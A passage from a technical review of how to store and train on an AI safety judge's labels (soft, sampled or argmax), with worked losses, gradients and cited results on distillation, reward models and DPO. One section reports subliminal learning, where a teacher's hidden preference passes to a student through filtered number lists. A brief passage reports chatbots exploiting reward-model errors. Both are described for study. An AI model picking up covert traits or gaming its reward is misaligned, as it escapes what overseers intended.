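*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives an explanation that works even with two options. It starts from an ideal teacher whose probabilities are the true ones. If 70% of the verdicts one could draw for the antidepressant item are "acceptable", this teacher gives "acceptable" a probability of 70%. The soft label is then the average of all the hard labels one could draw for the item.

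To see why that helps, suppose the judge gives "acceptable" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 80%. The usual training loss is the negative natural log of the probability the student assigns to the labeled verdict, which is 0.223 if the label is "acceptable" and 1.609 if it is "harmful". A sampled label produces the first loss 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, for an average of 0.639. The soft label weights the two losses by 0.7 and 0.3, so it produces 0.639 every time.

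Over a whole pool of items, the law of total variance splits the variation in the loss $\ell$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(\ell\mid x)\big]$$

The first part exists because some items $x$ have a higher average loss than others. The second comes from the luck of the draw within each item. Sampled labels have both parts, and soft labels have only the first. For the antidepressant item, the luck of the draw contributes

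$$0.7\times 0.3\times(1.609-0.223)^2\approx 0.40,$$

a standard deviation of 0.64, which is as large as the average loss itself. Averaging over $N$ independently drawn items divides the variance by $N$ for both kinds of label. The soft label's advantage disappears on items where the true distribution puts everything on one verdict, so all of it comes from contested items.

Menon and colleagues' hard labels are draws from the true distribution, so their result compares soft labels with sampled ones. The same arithmetic also shows where argmax labels stand:

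| Student's probability of "acceptable" | Loss on the soft label | Loss on a sampled label (mean ± standard deviation) | Loss on the argmax label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 ± 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 ± 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 1.39 ± 2.11 | 0.01 |

Argmax labels are as steady as soft ones, but they reward the wrong student. The loss on the soft label is lowest at the true 70%, and so is the average loss on sampled labels, while the loss on the argmax label keeps falling as the student approaches 100%. Sampled labels point to the right answer but take a while to do it. The average losses of the 70% and 80% students differ by only 0.028, and on a single sampled label that difference has a standard deviation of 0.247. It therefore takes about 77 sampled labels on such items before the standard error is as small as the difference. A soft label shows the difference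 on the first item. (The same luck of the draw also makes each training step noisier.)

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the variance result follows directly from the law above, and objects that the result doesn't explain why a lower-variance loss should make the student more accurate. Menon and colleagues partly answer this with a bound on the student's error on new data that tightens as the variance falls. In their simulation with known probabilities, a linear student trained on few examples was noticeably more accurate with the true probabilities than with hard labels, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples increased.

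That pattern fits other theory. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes an analysis of linear regression in which a well-chosen teacher can beat direct supervision when there are fewer training examples than parameters, but no teacher can when there are more. A developer with a very large number of contested items could therefore get much of the benefit of soft labels from sampled ones, if the student can combine what it learns from similar items.

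### When the teacher's probabilities are wrong

No real teacher has the true probabilities. Suppose the true split is 70–30 but the teacher gives 90–10. For the student at 80%, the teacher's soft label gives a loss of 0.362, while the average loss under the true split is 0.639. Labeling a million more items like this one leaves the gap of 0.277 unchanged, and a student that fits the labels perfectly outputs 90%.

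Menon and colleagues put the two sources of error into one bound. Let $R$ be the student's true expected loss, $\tilde R$ its average loss on $N$ items with the teacher's soft labels, $p^t$ the teacher's probabilities and $p^*$ the true ones. Then, for some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\le\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}\big[p^t(x)^{\top}\ell(x)\big]+C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\Big)^2$$

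where $\ell(x)$ lists the student's loss for each possible verdict. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the bias, and it doesn't contain $N$. In the example, six verdicts drawn from the true distribution would already give a better estimate of the student's loss than any number of soft labels from the 90–10 teacher. That is an argument for collecting some human votes. It isn't an argument for sampling from the judge, because verdicts drawn from a 90–10 judge have the same bias as its soft labels, plus the noise.

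A more accurate teacher doesn't always have better probabilities. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth, from 8 layers to 56, and used each one to teach an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers picked the right class more often, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. In a simulation, distorting a perfect teacher's probabilities without changing any of its top answers made the student worse in every case. A developer choosing a judge as teacher should therefore score its probabilities, for example by the average loss or squared error on items with human votes, as well as its agreement with the majority.

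The bound assumes that true probabilities exist. For the antidepressant answer, that depends on whose verdicts count, a difficulty that image classifiers mostly avoid. Doctors, patients and lawyers could each have a different split. Once the developer names a population, $p^*$ is the share of that population giving each verdict, and the judge's uncertainty is useful only as far as it tracks that share. Menon and colleagues make the same point when they say that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect uncertainty in the items rather than gaps in what the teacher has learned.

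The analysis also assumes that teacher and student train on separate samples. This assumption holds when a judge labels a fresh pool, but not when a new judge relabels the pool it was just trained on.

*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that soft labels lower variance and raise bias, but it measures bias relative to the single correct label. By that standard, a soft label of (0.7, 0.3) is biased even if exactly 30% of people would say "harmful". The paper recommends giving less weight to items where the softening effect dominates. This makes sense for photographs with one right answer, but on a contested item it could remove the information that the soft label was supposed to keep. Even on photographs, dropping those items entirely made the student models worse.

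### Rare classes can lose

Average accuracy can improve while accuracy on some classes gets worse. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and used it to teach a student model with the same design. Compared with training on the original hard labels, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points.

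On a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. The effect also occurs outside images and neural networks. In predicting who earns at least $50,000 a year, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

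The teacher's confident mistakes seem to be the cause. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the 100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. Rarity alone doesn't cause the damage, because on a ten-class dataset with the same imbalance, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class from 60.3% to 64.7%, presumably because the teacher had enough examples to learn even the rare classes.

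Their remedy is to weight the teacher's soft labels separately for each class. On held-out labeled items, they measure how much more probability the teacher gives to the right class than to the average wrong one, and use that margin as the weight. If the margin is negative, the weight is zero and the student learns only from the original labels. On the imbalanced 100-class dataset, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%. It didn't help the 100 worst classes in an imbalanced version of ImageNet, where accuracy was 1.4% with hard labels and 1.1% with either kind of distillation.

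These results concern verdicts that are rare in a dataset, which is a different problem from a 30% minority on a single item. They also provide little evidence for argmax labels, because the hard labels in the comparison were the correct ones. A developer who stored the top verdict of the same mistaken teacher would pass on its mistakes with more confidence than soft labels would. The results do support keeping human labels for the verdicts that the judge handles badly, since a judge that almost never recognizes a rare kind of harm can't teach it in any label format.

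### A model's doubt and people's disagreement

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, checked how well a model's uncertainty matches people's on handwritten digits, a simple case. They used MNIST and a synthetic dataset in which one model blended pairs of digits into ambiguous images and another supplied the labels. They asked 480 people to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9, and collected about six responses per image.

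The most common human answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic images. The model that labeled the synthetic images therefore often got even the top digit wrong by human standards.

Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small networks on three kinds of label for the synthetic images: the model's label distributions, the human majority as a hard label, and the human soft labels. For one of the networks, LeNet, these were the results on images where people had disagreed:

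| Trained on | Accuracy by the model's labels | Accuracy by the human majority | Distance from the human distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's label distributions | 88.0% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority, hard | 56.8% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Human hard labels brought the network closer to the spread of human opinion than the model's distributions did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The source of the labels mattered more than whether they were soft. Among labels from the same people, soft ones did clearly better than hard ones.

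The first column of results is misleading. The network trained on the model's labels looks far better than the others there, but not when it is scored against human judgments. A developer who tests each new judge on labels from the previous one could get the same false reassurance in every round.

Digits are easy to study but very different from safety judgments, and the synthetic labels came from only one method. Language models have read a great deal of human disagreement and may reproduce it better. Wang and Li found that the models' stated probabilities were closer to human votes than their top answers were. A developer would still need human votes on the kind of item being judged to know how reliable those probabilities are.

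### Traits that have nothing to do with the task

Labels can also pass on things that nobody asked the teacher about. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

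The student in this experiment learns only from text the teacher wrote. That text is a series of hard labels, so storing hard labels doesn't prevent the effect, and storing argmax labels may not either. When Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature, a preference for cats passed on most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles did so at higher temperatures. They suggest the result depends on how confident the teacher is at the few digits where its prediction differs from the student's. If it is confident, argmax output always contains the digit that carries the preference, but if it spreads its probability over several digits, the pattern appears only in sampled output.

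Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setup, a student answered "wolves" 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt from its training, but only 13% of the time with an empty one. Before training, the rate was 9%.

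Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached a different conclusion about LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all of its weights rather than using LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, although Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that teacher and student needed the same starting point. With hard labels, the effect was much weaker between differing models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students favored the chosen animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

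For soft labels, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The teacher's preference transferred to the student more consistently than with hard labels, and with less training. It transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In the closest comparison, students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Starting each new judge from a different base model may therefore reduce this kind of transfer with hard labels, but is less likely to help with soft ones.

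A judge's soft label holds much less information than the labels in these experiments, which gave probabilities for some 50,000 tokens at every position in a text. The judge's label gives only one probability per verdict. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of animals from the training loss, the transfer fell sharply, and a label that covers only "acceptable" and "harmful" leaves out such tokens automatically. But using fewer tokens isn't a reliable defense in itself, since keeping only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position produced more transfer than keeping them all. Neither team trained a judge on verdicts, so how much transfer a few numbers per item could produce remains untested. The risk is clearer when the developer also trains the student on the teacher's written reasoning, because it contains many more tokens that could transmit an unrelated preference.

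## Training the next judge on each kind of label

To train a new judge, the student, the developer shows it an item, reads its probability for each verdict and uses cross-entropy to measure how far those probabilities are from the stored label. The training software then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce that distance. Cross-entropy works for all three kinds of label, but argmax labels train the student toward different probabilities than sampled and soft labels do.

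### Three losses, two targets

Let $p_k$ be the teacher's probability for verdict $k$ and $q_k$ the student's. The losses on one item are

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k,\qquad L_{\text{sampled}}=-\log q_y,\qquad L_{\text{argmax}}=-\log q_m$$

where $y$ is a verdict drawn at random from $p$, and $m$ is the verdict with the highest $p$. The two hard losses are just the soft loss for a label with 1 on one verdict and 0 on the rest.

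The gradient shows which way a loss pushes the student's logits. For cross-entropy, it is the student's probabilities $q$ minus the label, so a soft label $p$ gives $q-p$. A sampled label gives $q-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the drawn verdict and zeros elsewhere. Since $e_y$ averages to $p$ over many draws, this gradient averages to $q-p$. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this equality in *Same Target, Different Basins* and test it on images.

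Suppose the teacher puts 70% probability on "acceptable" for the antidepressant answer and the student currently puts 80%. A positive gradient lowers the student's logit for "acceptable", and a negative one raises it.

| Label | Gradient on the "acceptable" logit |
| --- | --- |
| Soft | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 |
| Sampled, "acceptable" drawn (70% of draws) | 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 |
| Sampled, "harmful" drawn (30% of draws) | 0.80 − 0 = +0.80 |
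| Average over sampled labels | +0.10 |
| Argmax | 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 |

The soft label moves the student down toward 70%. Most sampled labels move it up, but the rarer "harmful" labels move it down four times as far, so on average they also move it toward 70%. The argmax label always moves it up, and its gradient approaches zero only as the student approaches 100%.

The equality holds only for labels drawn at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the student learns the sharpened 85–15 split instead.

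Sampling has a cost in noise. The average squared length of the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q-e_y\rVert^2=\lVert q-p\rVert^2+1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

The first term is what a soft label would give, and the rest is noise from sampling. For a 70–30 item, the noise is $1-0.49-0.09=0.42$, while the first term is 0.02 for the student at 80%. The noise doesn't depend on $q$, so it stays at 0.42 even when the student's probabilities are already right. The noise is about 0.02 for a 99–1 item and reaches 0.5 for a 50–50 one. On a trained network, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a correlation of 0.94 between how much people disagreed about an image and how much the gradient varied.

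Averaging the gradients over a batch of 128 items like this one cuts the noise to about 0.003, well below the 0.02.

### Fresh draws and stored draws

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. They trained an image classifier from scratch on 8,000 of the photographs for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other 2,000, repeating this with ten random seeds. For sampled labels, they drew a new label for every photograph at the start of each epoch.

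The main measure was the average cross-entropy between people's votes and the model's probabilities on the test photographs. Even a perfect model would have a cross-entropy above zero, because people disagree. The last column below shows the correlation between people's uncertainty about a photograph and the model's.

| Training labels | Loss against human votes | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correlation with human uncertainty |
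| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft | 0.510 | 86.9% | 1.9% | 0.39 |
| Sampled, redrawn each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 1.9% | 0.39 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 7.0% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote, smoothed | 0.626 | 85.9% | 6.0% | 0.21 |

Soft and sampled labels were statistically indistinguishable on all four measures, as expected from their equal gradients. Training on majority votes, which are the argmax labels of a human panel, reduced accuracy only slightly but made the model's probabilities much worse. Smoothing the majority label made the model less confident but no better at identifying which photographs people disagreed about. Of the four label types, smoothed labels gave the lowest correlation with human uncertainty.

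The tie between soft and sampled labels disappears if the developer draws each label once and keeps it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested keeping each draw for several epochs before replacing it.

| Epochs before a new draw | Different draws per photograph | Loss against human votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.669 |

Every longer interval did worse than fresh draws with all five seeds. With four draws per photograph, the loss was already about three quarters of the way from the fresh-draw result to the majority-voting result. A stored dataset with one sampled label per item is a more extreme case than any row of this table, because the student sees the same draw in every epoch.

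The equality of gradients applies to a draw that the student hasn't learned from yet. If the stored label for the antidepressant answer is "harmful", every epoch pushes the student toward "harmful", with no "acceptable" draws to offset it. A student with enough capacity eventually memorizes the label, and its probability for "harmful" approaches 100%, even though the teacher gave 30%. Similar items labeled "acceptable" can limit this, but only if the student treats them as similar.

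A developer who fine-tunes a judge for a single epoch has nothing to fix, because the judge sees each sampled label only once. With more epochs, the remedy is to store the teacher's probabilities rather than the sampled verdicts. The developer can then train on the soft labels directly or redraw a verdict each time the item comes up. Redrawing is convenient with standard fine-tuning software, which usually takes text as the target and needs a custom loss to train on probabilities.

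### When there are only a few votes

A soft label averaged from a few votes is itself noisy. Five votes on a 70–30 item are unanimous 17% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh imitated this situation by drawing between 5 and 50 votes per photograph from the full human distribution. They compared three ways of using the same votes, with five seeds each:

| How the votes were used | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
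| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged into a soft label | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| One vote drawn at random each epoch | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| One vote per epoch, in rotation | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |

Single votes gave a lower loss than averages in every column. Both aim at the same target, so the advantage can't come from better labels. The noise in single votes probably makes it harder for the student to fit the chance patterns in a small sample. Consistent with this, the advantage was larger on photographs where the few votes happened to be further from the full distribution. The networks trained on single votes also settled in flatter regions, where small changes to their weights raised the loss less.

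The evidence is weak, though. Even if all five seeds agree, the $p$-value can't be below 0.031, and no single comparison is significant after correcting for all twelve (the table omits a variant of the rotation in a different order). The soft-label loss also rose between 25 and 50 votes, which better labels shouldn't cause, so chance differences between runs must be about as large as the effect. Still, keeping the individual votes takes no extra effort and lets a developer try both methods.

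A related decision is whether to collect more votes per item or label more items. Li and colleagues got better results from one vote on each of 50,000 prompts than from ten votes on each of 5,000, which they credit to the greater variety of prompts. But they also used different training methods, reinforcement learning for the single votes and ordinary fine-tuning for the averages. Fine-tuning taught the judge to write the average as text, and a loss on text doesn't account for 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than 0.1 is.

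Another of their results suggests that the choice of reward mattered. Besides the Brier reward, Li and colleagues tried a logarithmic reward, which is the sampled-label loss with its sign reversed (apart from a limit on extreme values). With the same 50,000 votes, its squared error on Gemma was 0.093, only slightly better than the 0.097 from fine-tuning on averages. On Qwen it was worse, at 0.119 against 0.114. They suspect that the logarithmic reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. The evidence for using many single votes therefore comes largely from the Brier reward.

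### Soft labels and majority labels on human data

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. ChaosNLI has 100 human votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN has about 7 votes per item on politeness. The third dataset was 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many on which people disagreed. In each case, they trained a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained model, with ten seeds.

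| Dataset | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels brought the model closer to the human votes on all three datasets. Accuracy rose on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two. In the paper's results, divergence fell by 32% on the photographs and by 13% and 16% on the text datasets. The average reduction is therefore about 20%, although the paper gives it as 32%.

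The soft-label models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely, though not by enough to rely on. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticizes a 2025 study that reports the same 0.28 correlation for not comparing soft labels with label smoothing. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the lower divergence comes from learning where people disagree and how much from being less confident in general.

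Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the problem. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied models that rate the severity of cyberbullying, using comments with five human labels each. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance from the human label distribution was 0.318 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.233 for one trained on the distributions. Calibrating the majority-trained model afterward recovered most of the label distribution.

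This helps a developer who has inherited a judge trained on majority labels and can collect some human votes, but it helps less if the only labels available for calibration are an earlier judge's argmax labels. If the earlier judge gives "acceptable" a 70% probability on each of a thousand similar items, all thousand argmax labels are "acceptable", and a student that gives it 99% looks well calibrated against them.

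#### Which direction of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Singh and colleagues measure the forward direction, $D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which differs from the soft-label loss only by a constant. Their reason for rejecting the reverse direction, $D(q\,\Vert\,p)$, is wrong and could mislead a developer. They claim that for $p=(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ its minimum is at $q=(1,0,0)$, the argmax label.

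A student that can represent $p$ minimizes both the forward and reverse divergences by copying it, because both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. For example, the reverse divergence is $\log(1/0.6)\approx 0.51$ at $q=(1,0,0)$ and 0 at $q=p$. A judge that puts a softmax over a few verdicts can represent any split it needs to.

Reverse KL divergence is known for picking one option, which it does when the student can't match the target, such as when a curve with one peak is fitted to data with two. It equals $\sum_k q_k\log q_k-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, where $q$ is the student's distribution and $p$ is the teacher's. If the developer drops the first sum, it becomes an argmax loss, which is minimized by putting all the probability on the teacher's most probable verdict. A developer could do this by accident by rewarding a judge with the teacher's log probability for the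 verdict it gives.

Still, a good reason to prefer the forward direction is that it penalizes the student more for neglecting a minority verdict. If the teacher gives "harmful" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 1%, the forward divergence is 0.78 and the reverse is 0.31.

### What soft labels cost on items where people agree

Averages over a whole dataset can hide a trade-off. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled its comments as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of all the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then fine-tuned two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels and on soft labels of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

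The choice of label type made almost no difference to how well the models predicted the majority. Soft labels slightly reduced the average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes across the three dialects, from 25.4 to 24.3 percentage points.

That small gain combined a larger gain on contested comments with a loss on unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga made eight comparisons, using two models on four test sets (one per dialect and one combined). The soft-label model was closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of the eight, but further from them on unanimous comments in six. The loss was in the probabilities, not in how often the model got the majority verdict right. Soft labels had mostly moved the predictions away from 0 and 1 on all comments, which helps only where annotators disagree.

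A model that identified contested comments could avoid the tradeoff, but none of these models did. Ranking comments by the model's uncertainty placed a contested comment above a unanimous one 60–66% of the time with soft labels, compared with 50% by chance. A simple model based only on which words were present scored 59–60%.

However, three votes are a weak test of unanimity. If 70% of native speakers would call a comment sexist, three of them chosen at random will agree 37% of the time. The wider population would probably have disagreed about some of the "unanimous" comments, so the scores may understate the accuracy of a model that hedged on them.

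Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained models with a separate output for each annotator. These models came closest to the annotators overall, with an average error of 23.5 points, but they marked fewer comments as contested than the soft-label models did. The method requires a record of who cast each vote, so a developer could use it with several AI judges, but not with repeated samples from a single judge.

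### Keeping only the largest probabilities

Some developers don't store the whole distribution. A service may return only the few most probable tokens, or the developer may drop small probabilities to save space. Storage becomes a serious problem when the student learns from every token the teacher writes, as it might if it learns the teacher's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing the full distribution at each position for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. They show that keeping only the top $k$ probabilities gives the student a biased target, while random draws from the distribution don't.

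Suppose a judge has four verdicts with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the developer keeps the top two. Let $S$ be the total that remains, here 0.85. The gradient on the logit of a kept verdict is

$$S\,q_i-p_i$$

instead of $q_i-p_i$, and it is zero when $q_i=p_i/S$. The student therefore aims for 70.6% and 29.4%. The two dropped verdicts have a gradient of $S\,q_i$, which is always positive, so training pushes their probabilities toward zero. This happens even if the developer leaves the stored numbers at 60% and 25% rather than scaling them up to add to 1. With $k=1$, the method becomes argmax labeling with a weight on each item.

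If the developer instead draws 20 verdicts at random from the judge's distribution and stores how often each came up, a verdict with 5% probability will appear once on average. It will be missing from some items and too frequent on others, but its average share is still 5%, so the average gradient is correct. For any single item, the top $k$ probabilities are closer to the full distribution than $k$ random draws would be. But the top-$k$ errors are all in the same direction, so more training data doesn't cancel them.

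Anshumann and colleagues tested this by training student language models with 300 million parameters on the predictions of a model ten times as large. Calibration error here is the average gap between a student's confidence and its accuracy.

| What the student learned from | Loss on text | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text alone | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 probabilities | 3.04 | 10.6% |
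| Top 12 probabilities | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 300 probabilities | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Random draws, about 12 different tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| The full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

The student did worse with only the teacher's top 12 probabilities than with no teacher, because the resulting gradient pointed 58 degrees away from the full distribution's gradient and was 2.4 times as long. With 12 randomly drawn tokens, the student did as well as with the full distribution, because the gradient was only 4 degrees off and had the right length.

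Truncation is possible when a judge has many verdicts to choose from, such as scores from 1 to 99 or a long list of harm categories, but not when it has only two. If a service returns only the top few probabilities, the developer can assign the remaining probability to an extra verdict called "other". Anshumann and colleagues tried this with the top 50 tokens, and it reduced the loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and the calibration error from 2.2% to 0.4%. With this method, the verdicts that were kept get the correct gradient, but the student doesn't learn how the remaining probability is divided among the rare verdicts grouped under "other".

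### Soft labels in reward models

Many judges compare two answers, and the model that learns from them is often a reward model. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the difference between the scores sets the probability that A is better than B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice, that probability is $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. With a judge that gives A a probability of $p$, the soft-label loss is

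$$L=-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models with this loss. The loss is lowest when $r_A-r_B=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is a score gap of 0.85 for a 70–30 pair and 0.04 for a 51–49 pair. With an argmax label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even for the 51–49 pair.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, compared soft labels with single sampled ones. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as the teacher to label a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs of answers. Two small students learned either from the teacher's probability or from one verdict sampled from it. The paper also tested labels with three or five levels, chosen at random so that the average label still equaled the teacher's probability. With levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, a probability of 0.8 becomes 1 in 60%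 of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The figures are averages of five runs, and the new pairs came from RewardBench.

| Label | Llama 1B, similar pairs | Llama 1B, new pairs | Gemma 2B, similar pairs | Gemma 2B, new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| One sampled verdict | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

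Judges trained on soft labels did about five percentage points better on pairs unlike those in training, but the kind of label hardly mattered on pairs similar to the training ones. A developer who tests a new judge only on held-out items from the same pool could therefore easily conclude that sampled labels are just as good. Soft labels with only three levels gave most of the gain, so letting a judge answer "about the same" already helps a lot.

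Liu and colleagues also prove that a model never fits random noise more easily with soft labels than with sampled labels that have the same average, which tightens the usual bounds on the model's error on new data. As in Menon and colleagues' analysis, reducing noise doesn't correct a teacher whose probabilities are wrong.

Another experiment varied the share of tied pairs in the training data. A mixture worked about as well as data with no ties, and sometimes better. With ties alone, accuracy on new pairs fell to 49% for Gemma and 44% for Llama, because a reward model can fit every 50–50 label by giving all answers the same score. A developer who wants to train on contested pairs therefore also needs some clear ones.

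#### One gap for two kinds of disagreement

The score gap doesn't show why a pair is close. A gap of zero can mean that two answers are nearly identical and nobody can choose between them, or that they are very different and each has passionate supporters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) confirms that reward models trained on soft labels represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

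One comparison of soft and majority labels on human preference datasets with divided votes gave mixed accuracy results. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the MultiPref dataset, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but soft labels gave higher accuracy on a second benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%). After training on HelpSteer3, soft labels gave higher accuracy on both.

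Training a chatbot with the reward models showed a clearer difference between majority and soft labels. With majority labels, the chatbot soon learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and its quality fell quickly according to a separate, stronger reward model. The same rapid decline was not reported with soft labels. When the reward models only picked the best of several finished answers, the two kinds of label performed about equally well, so the decline seems to come from training the chatbot heavily on scores that are too far apart.

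Their own proposal gives each answer two numbers, an average score $r$ and a spread $s$. The probability that A wins is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive answer can then have a high average and a large spread. Comparisons alone can't determine the two numbers, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two rough labels per answer, which say whether it is above a low bar and above a high one.

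With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose to between 78% and 82%, and the chatbots stayed stable. Some of the improvement may come from extra information, since another reward model or AI judges supplied the rough labels. The method lets a developer record disagreement separately from the gap. But Fang and colleagues also found that subtracting part of the spread from an answer's score led to better choices by their measure, and doing so penalizes answers for being divisive.

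### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Developers can also train a chatbot on preferences without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the chatbot's own probabilities for the two answers in place of scores. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the chatbot would write an answer, and $\pi_0$ the same probability before training. The quantity that replaces the score gap is

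$$h=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. The ordinary DPO loss for a pair in which A won is $-\log\sigma(h)$, an argmax-style loss that keeps pushing $h$ upward. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes DPO as classification with hard labels, and two of its variants as the same thing with soft labels. In the original version of one of them, conservative DPO, the soft label is a constant such as (0.9, 0.1) for every pair, much like the clamped labels in *Constitutional AI*.

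Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, put the judge's probability for each pair into conservative DPO and compared the result with a method of their own. Their method replaces the winning and losing answers' probabilities with weighted geometric averages of the two, which simplifies to multiplying $h$ by $2p-1$:

$$L_{\text{conservative}}=-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h),\qquad L_{\text{geometric}}=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big)$$

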